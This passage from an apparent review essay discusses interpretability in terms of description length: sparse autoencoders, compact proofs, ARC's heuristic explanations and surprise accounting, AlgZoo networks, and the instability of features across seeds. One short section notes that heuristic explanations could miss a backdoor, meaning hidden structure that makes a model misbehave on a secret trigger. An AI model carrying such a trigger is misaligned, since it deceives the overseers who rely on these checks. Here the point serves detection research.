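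Over a long enough text, the bits needed to send the dictionary once become negligible. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves them out, which is reasonable for describing individual inputs but not for describing a whole model. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, includes them and spreads them over the tokens that use the dictionary. Its shortest codes grouped directions into blocks of about three dimensions.

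### Describing the structure as well

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply description length to a model's structure. They draw the model as boxes joined by wires, where each box stands for a function. In their sense, an explanation is faithful if someone could use it to rebuild the function of every box it covers, to within a chosen error. This is stricter than matching the model's output. They measure complexity by

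$$\underbrace{L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_{f} L(f)}_{\text{representation}} \;+\; \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpretation}},$$

where the sum runs over the boxes' functions $f$, and $L^{\text{int}}$ is the cost of translating those functions into terms a person understands. The total is an upper bound on the length of the explanation. They set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it.

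A compressive refinement redraws the diagram to shorten the representation without changing what the model computes. One example is a toy linear classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. Drawn as a single box, it takes 2,096 bits to describe, at 8 bits per parameter and 16 per box or wire. A version with three boxes, in which the colour box has an unnecessary connection from the animal pathway, takes 1,824. Cutting that connection reduces the total to 1,744 and makes the diagram easier to explain. Because everything in the model is linear, multiplying the two boxes on the animal pathway into one would reduce the total further, to 1,136 bits.

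Gauderis and colleagues prove that a refinement improves the total if and only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. The proof applies to any code that already gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. But choosing such a code is the hardest part, because it requires knowing in advance what people find easy to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures, in the hope that the regularities a capable model exploits are often ones that people understand.

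Gauderis and colleagues work through only one example, the toy classifier. To automate the search in a large model, researchers would need efficient ways to measure both faithfulness and complexity. Gauderis and colleagues leave this to future work, along with describing the parts and checking the descriptions. They also point out that standard complexity measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

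### What should be short?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ask what kind of description interpretability should try to shorten. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of activations, which in the Dallas example is a list of active latents such as "Texas" and "capital". The paper's method splits the weights into simple pieces to shorten the description of the weights that matter on a given input, such as those that turn "Dallas" into "Texas".

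Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computational graph, the operations that lead from the input to the output. For "Austin", the description would have to include exactly how the signals for "Texas" and "capital" combine. A short list of weights is only a proxy for a short description, since a few weights can take part in a complicated computation. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

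They also describe a way to cheat, which is to invent a separate set of weights for each training text that produces the right output, and declare that the network uses only that set on that text. The description for each text would be one item long and match the output perfectly, but together the descriptions would form a giant lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

To exclude such cases, they require that removing any combination of the supposedly unused parts leaves the output almost unchanged. Explanations of single inputs can then be combined, because the parts needed for one text and the parts needed for another together still give the right output on both. They are unsure whether their decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model meets this requirement well enough.

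### Pruned, quantised and distilled models

Engineers routinely shrink models by pruning, which deletes weights; quantisation, which stores them with fewer bits; and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The resulting model may be no easier to understand, even if its file is much smaller and its behaviour is nearly the same.

Experiments with pruning give little support for this. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning an image classifier made its units neither more nor less interpretable until accuracy began to fall. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whole circuits in a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. On average, the circuit for recognising one class of object took up 15.0% of the original model's 74,160 nodes. Zhang then removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model. At equal faithfulness,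 the new circuits were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but only because the whole model had fewer.

Quantisation can change the features while performance stays about the same. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded most of the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a model with roughly two billion parameters, from 16 bits to 6. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 4% on one test and fell on another. But only 51.3% of the latents kept nearly the same pattern of activity, and the rest became blurred. Duan used a dictionary trained on the original model, so the rounded model may be just as easy to explain with a new dictionary, but an explanation of the original may not carry over.

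Distillation can lose a mechanism entirely. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 Small with DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters and half as many layers. In one task, the models completed sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". GPT-2 Small preferred the right name (here, Anna) 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the right name, but none of DistilGPT-2's heads did this.

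In another task, the model has to name an end year later than a given start year. DistilGPT-2 kept 88% of GPT-2's performance on this task, and a head in its layer 4 closely reproduced the attention pattern of a head in GPT-2's layer 9. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning can do similar damage by disabling a circuit or reversing its effect, and that perplexity may not reveal this.

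Training a model to be sparse from the start produces smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping as few as one weight in a thousand non-zero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same prediction error. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

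Part of the contrast with Zhang's result comes from counting connections instead of nodes. But Gao and colleagues also worked out by hand what the parts of three circuits did, which took about a day's work per circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in sparse models, up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on prediction error had an interpretable role, compared with 0–3% in ordinary models.

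Even for these models, the description is longer than the number of non-zero weights suggests, because it must also include their positions. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, this takes about 11 bits per non-zero weight, the same as for each exception among the million requests. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

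## Proofs, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A short description of a model can still be wrong, so it has to be checked against the model. The strictest check is a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a tiny transformer that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points and found that all of them work in much the same way, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next number down, so the largest gets the most. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

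Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy, which a program computes from the model's weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations this takes. At one extreme, the program runs the model on all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and at the other it does no computation and gives a minimum of 0%. The researchers had to use what they knew about the model to get a useful result between these extremes.

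| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify each part | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| No computation | 0 | 0% |

Treating attention and copying separately lets the program check only lists with at most three different numbers, because success on those guarantees success on related lists. This takes about four million times less computation than running every input. The 70.2% proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the least favourable one each time. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points for the same model.

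Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model. They measured this understanding by counting the free values still needed to specify the model's behaviour once a proof's assumptions are granted. The count was about a billion for brute force and a few thousand for the shortest proofs. More accurate understanding also gave better guarantees for the same proof length. Several proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, and their guarantees were better in models where this was closer to the truth.

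Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method can be used to grade any mechanistic explanation, however it was found. A verifier program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed bound. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and needing little compute to get it indicates that the explanation is simple.

### Why worst cases defeat proofs

No explanation of a network is exact, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out causes the largest possible error. Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention pattern one at a time, and each simplification introduced a small error. Because they could not rule out these errors combining in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

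This gets worse with size. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 unexplained parts each shift an output by 0.001, up or down. If the directions are unrelated, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.001 = 0.1$. In the worst case, all the shifts go the same way and the total is 10. With a hundred times as many parts, the typical total grows tenfold and the worst case a hundredfold. In a deep network, each layer also passes its errors on to the next.

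The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, took it as a reason to look for alternatives to proofs. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. One of its examples is that mathematicians have not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but expect it because they see no reason for the digits to favour one value over another.

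### Presuming no structure

ARC's alternative, a heuristic explanation, turns that kind of expectation into a method. The method treats the parts of a system as unrelated by default, accounts for any structure that someone has pointed out, and produces a best guess. The guess changes if someone points out more structure.

Interpretability researchers already reason heuristically. In an image classifier, a curve-detecting neuron may feed into a later curve-detecting neuron, and the weights between them look like a sensible circuit. Another neuron could in principle cancel the first one's effect. A proof would have to rule that out, but researchers normally assume no such neuron exists until somebody finds one.

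*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) applied the approach to the transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. Its reasoning roughly follows the 95.3% proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

A heuristic explanation can be wrong without warning. For example, it can miss a backdoor, which is hidden structure that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will find such structure, and expects to need to search during training, while the structure is forming.

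### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation has no guarantee to grade, so ARC scores it by how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits, and an event with probability $p$ contributes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An explanation adds to the first term whenever it relies on something that could easily have been otherwise. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be, given the explanation.

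ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The two halves arrange their gates differently, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

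| Structure noticed so far | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, so 256 TRUE outputs account for 256 bits of surprise. The next row takes into account that an OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. The final gate could equally have been an AND, so specifying that it is an OR adds 1 bit, but each TRUE now has probability 0.75 and accounts for only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits.

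The third row is based on 15 pairs of wires, each made up of a wire in the top half and its counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair could have either matched or differed, so the pattern contributes 15 bits of surprise.

The two halves therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. The explanation still treats the AND and OR gates as random, and each of the three layers of gates halves the correlation, because paired gates keep their outputs opposite only when they are of different types. When they are of the same type, the opposition averages out. The final gate receives two values with a correlation of −0.125. Both are false with probability $(1-0.125)/4 = 0.21875$, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. This saves slightly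 over 15 bits, barely enough to offset the bits needed to describe the pattern.

The last row adds the fact that each gate in the top half is paired with a gate of the other type, AND or OR, in the bottom half. Specifying this for the seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, negating the inputs of a gate and swapping AND with OR negates its output, so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. Since a statement or its opposite is always true, nothing is left to explain.

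Noticing the pattern of NOT gates saved almost no bits by itself, but noticing both that pattern and the other gates saved 84 bits. A search that keeps a part of an explanation only if that part helps a lot by itself could easily stop at 107 bits.

In ARC's account, there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer generated the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR, so the total surprise of 23 bits roughly matches the design that went into it.

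### Lookup tables and reference classes

This scoring does not assume that a compact explanation exists. A table listing all 256 outputs would explain the circuit poorly, because its total surprise is 256 bits rather than 23. But if a network has memorised facts that follow no rule, ARC accepts a lookup table as a full explanation unless another explanation has lower total surprise. A long tail of special cases would therefore keep the total high under any explanation.

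Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length but has a different purpose. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't mention the circuit. A heuristic explanation has to account for why this particular circuit always gives TRUE.

The method's choice of reference class is arbitrary. In reply to a commenter, the post's author agreed that counting the final OR gate as 1 bit assumes that every gate is either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. If there were four equally likely types, including the two that test whether their inputs differ or match, the final gate would count as 2 bits and the seven pairs as 14, which would raise the total from 23 to 31. The author said that ARC was working on the problem but had not resolved the core issue. The choice changes little in a circuit with 15 gates, but the totals could differ much more for a language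 model, because nobody has a natural list of the parts that training might have produced instead.

### Models with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. To explain a model by ARC's standard, a researcher must estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The explanation amounts to full understanding only if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

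ARC has spent most time on recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and keep a small memory $h$. These ones find the position of the second-largest number. At each step, the memory changes according to

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the number just read and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another matrix converts the memory into a score for each position.

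The smallest of the three models that ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters. It takes lists of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, whether the model is right depends only on which coefficient is larger. In the other two, its accuracy depends on $a_0$ and $a_1$ being nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. This mismatch gives a predicted error rate of 1 in $2\pi\times 2{,}048$, or about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the actual rate.

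Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits. The comparisons in the four regions add 4 bits in total, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. The total is about 40 bits, compared with 320 for the weights at 32 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation involved, so it regards the model as fully understood. The analysis also led to a perfect version of the model in which every weight is 1 or −1. One of its neurons ends up holding $x_1-x_0$ when that is positive, and the other holds $x_0-x_1$ when that is positive.

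The next model has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region one by one would already take too much computation to count as an adequate explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC says it more or less fully understands this model, though with less confidence.

The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found some features in it. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others help to compute the largest number with some other position left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and hand-built a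 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time.

But the hand-built network is a better explanation of how to do the task than of how the trained model does it. The researchers made sense of five neurons, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. They could not match most of the trained neurons to ones in their own design. They had also ignored small approximation errors, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. An explanation of a model that is wrong 4.7% of the time has to cover its mistakes as well as its method, and the approximation errors may partly explain those mistakes. Brute force doesn't help, since the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

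ARC challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. One commenter closely fitted the activity of four neurons with a simple formula involving the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another, Martin Keane, sorted neurons into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy. Neither turned these findings into an accuracy estimate, and there seems to be no published solution.

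### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is the obvious rival to any explanation. To learn how often a model fails, run it on many random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that explanations can always do at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Take a network $M$ with weights $\theta$. According to the principle, there is an explanation $\pi$, no longer than a constant times the length of $\theta$, and an estimator $G$ that uses it to satisfy

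$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and $G$ may take only about as long as those runs would. The variable $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without $c$, $\pi$ could just contain the answer.

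$G$ must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that $G$ deduces its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. Suppose an uninformative explanation gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and $G$ then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but $G$ must return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs behave the same way.

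The argument for the conjecture is that large deviations have causes. If a logic circuit should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time, perhaps its gates are correlated because they share inputs, and $\pi$ can contain a description of that correlation. Or perhaps only 10 of its 100 inputs matter, and 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten happen to give 1. Then $\pi$ can contain a list of the ten inputs, and $G$ can check the combinations.

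This would be most useful for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, sampling needs about $10^{18}$ runs to observe it once. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates. An explanation could in principle cover cases that nobody has observed, which bears on the worry that short descriptions miss the rare cases that matter most.

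### Estimates without running the network

In May 2026 ARC showed that deduction can be more efficient than sampling in one setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained, randomly weighted networks, made only of MLP layers, on normally distributed inputs.

Calculating a neuron's average output can take much less computation than estimating it by sampling. If a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.399$. Getting within about 0.001 of that by sampling takes roughly 340,000 samples. It is difficult to do a similar calculation for layers of neurons that influence one another.

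Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are statistics of increasing order. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell curve and measure how far the activations depart from one. The method can directly compute how multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants. For ReLU, it uses polynomial approximations. It ignores cumulants above some order $K$ and reads off the average at the end.

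For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. When the target error is small enough, the best version of the method matches the accuracy of sampling in about $1/n$ of the time. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and tested the method with ReLU. At width 256, it was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, it became less efficient than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

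The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost certainly have included no cases. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

This is evidence for the principle, but we can infer little from it about trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that a random network needs no explanation $\pi$, because it contains no structure to point out. Training creates structure, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts that this will make particular high-order cumulants important. The method would then need advice about which ones to track. Wu and colleagues also assume that the input distribution has a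 known mathematical form, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of human text.

### Deeper networks

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, offered prizes for estimating the outputs of random networks from their weights. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

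One entrant, Pepper (2026), tried to avoid sampling. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* combined cumulants with learned corrections, but its squared error was about four times that of running the network on evenly spread inputs with the same amount of arithmetic. Tracking all third-order cumulants would have required at least 1.4 times the computing budget, and a substitute that needed less computation lost much of the information in the deeper layers. When Pepper supplied the true averages and covariances at every layer, the same method beat sampling by a factor of 4.7. The individual steps therefore seem accurate enough, but errors in the summary statistics build up over 32 layers.

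*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entries, describes a stronger mechanistic estimator whose error was still 7.94 times that of a carefully structured set of samples. Mechanistic estimates worked better when combined with sampling. One team calculated what the average activations should be at layer 9 and used the difference from its samples to correct the final result, which reduced the error by 17.6%. Leading samplers also used some structure, such as by skipping neurons that were never active in a particular network.

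Phase 2 closed in October 2026, and its results do not seem to be public yet. The organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2. Their own successful tests with four layers also had a ratio of 1/64. A language model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would have a ratio of about 1/100. The contest may therefore overstate how much of an obstacle depth is in large models and understate the difficulty of handling the structure that training creates.

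### From 432 parameters to billions

ARC argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding these tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is convincing if "fully" is meant in ARC's sense. The researchers can see all 432 parameters, know the exact task and can test every neuron, but they still can't derive the network's accuracy. Circuits in language models usually leave part of even a single behaviour unexplained, so there is little reason to think that finding more of them would ever give a full account.

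The failure is weaker evidence against more modest goals. By the usual standards of circuit research, an account of five neurons that also suggests a working design would be a respectable result. The 432-parameter model also differs from a large language model in that it uses the same 16 neurons at every step and seems to need nearly all of them, whereas a large model has enough capacity to handle some tasks separately.

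Even a full understanding of a model might not be compact. The explanation of the 10-parameter model takes about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, explaining a model with 70 billion parameters would take 280 billion bits, or 35 gigabytes. One tiny network is a poor basis for extrapolation, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be short. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The explanations are meant for an algorithm to use, and ARC allows them to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people.

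An explanation of that kind would still be a description, because it would allow predictions that nobody could make from the raw weights. It could help catch rare failures even if nobody read it. But if it is as long as the network, it is not a compact set of mechanisms.

ARC suggests that a shorter explanation might come from finding a structured probability distribution from which a trained network's weights could plausibly be a random draw. The distribution would describe the structure that training put into the weights, and the rest would be noise that cumulant methods could handle. The length of the distribution's description would then measure how much structure the network contains, whether or not a person could read it. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated. For example, a network could begin by scrambling its own weights, and the structure worth describing would then be in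 the scrambled result.

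## Whether a model has one true set of features

Most researchers who want an explanation shorter than the network hope to list a model's features and the links between them. This description is compact only if the list is finite, is the same whoever makes it, and has entries that don't break down into smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they tested whether sparse autoencoders find such units.

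### Splitting and absorption

Base64 is a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "hello world" becomes "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=". In one small transformer, a dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one each for letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. This is called feature splitting. It is not obvious which dictionary comes closest to the model's own features.

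Perhaps the fine features are real and small dictionaries merge them. The latent for digits fits this view, because it promotes digits as the next token less than the others do. Neighbouring digits usually form a single token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the model's predictions reflect that.

But splitting can also happen when the activations have no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial activations that formed two round clusters. Training penalises a dictionary for reconstruction error and lack of sparsity. Over a wide range of settings, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

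Absorption is related to splitting but more troublesome. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". It did not activate on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. This latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but removing it had no significant effect after the researchers had taken out its "starts with S" component.

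The pressure for sparsity explains this. In a toy version, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. With one latent for each, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. Alternatively, the specific latent can write both features' directions while the general latent stays off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average falls to 0.25. If a share $\delta$ of the general feature's direction moves into the specific latent, the sparsity penalty is

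$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general only}},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on such data, it ended up with the absorbed version. When the features occurred independently, it recovered each one correctly.

They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in larger and sparser dictionaries. The highest average rates were around 35%. That figure covers only first letters and depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand, so the rate for other concepts could be quite different.

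An accurate description of the "starts with S" latent has to list its exceptions, such as "short". Absorption can therefore produce a long tail of special cases that come from the dictionary and may not exist in the model. Smaller dictionaries are also unreliable because they tend to merge features that often occur together. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they decompose weights instead of activations.

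### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

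Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 46 degrees). They called the rest reconstruction latents and used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding them.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the dictionary half its size. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and its latents were not just coarse versions of those in the larger one.

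Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, which suggested they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of the entries, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

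The entries also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. This makes sense because training for sparsity favours giving each combination of properties its own latent, even when that takes a far larger dictionary. For example, three properties with 100 values each can be represented by 300 basic latents, with three active at a time, or by a million combined latents, with only one active at a time.

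The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder itself, so its entries may be no more basic than the latents it divides up. Shi and colleagues point out that the test used only the decoder's weights, without checking activations or intervening on the model. The direction for Einstein overlaps with directions for science and Germany, but the model may still use it as a single unit.

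### The same data with a different seed

Uniqueness is easier to test. An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which depend on the random seed. If a model had one set of features and autoencoders reliably found it, they would find the same features whatever the seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between dictionaries of about 33,000 trained on Pythia-160M. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary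 appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. Any single run therefore misses features that a person would find sensible.

Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents matched across seeds. But their dictionaries had only 3,072 latents, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The type of autoencoder matters too. Leask and colleagues used the older ReLU type, which penalises the total strength of active latents. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the TopK type, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the others to zero. They confirmed that TopK latents depend more on the seed than ReLU latents do.

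*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on a middle layer of GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. It defined a latent as stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
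| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In this comparison, dictionary types that explained more variance had fewer stable latents. But this trade-off is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the most stable latents of several TopK runs, and after brief further training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

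### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. Using 96 TopK runs, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either some stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Stable latents more often stood for phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "so as to", while unstable ones more often responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor".

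The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of the remaining latents divide up the same region of activation space in different ways.

A map shows how this can happen. If every house in a town stands on one of two streets, one running east and the other north, the streets are natural axes, because each house can be located by its distance along one of them. If the houses are scattered over a field, other axes work just as well as east and north. A house 3 km east and 4 km north of the centre is also 4.95 km northeast and 0.71 km northwest of it. Two surveyors could agree on exactly where the field is and still choose different axes.

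In symbols, an activation in an $r$-dimensional subspace has the form $zV$, where the rows of $V$ are the axes and $z$ holds the coordinates. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$zV = (zR^{-1})(RV),$$

so the new axes $RV$ reconstruct the activation equally well. The data identify the subspace, but they identify the axes only if one choice makes the coordinates clearly sparser than the rest.

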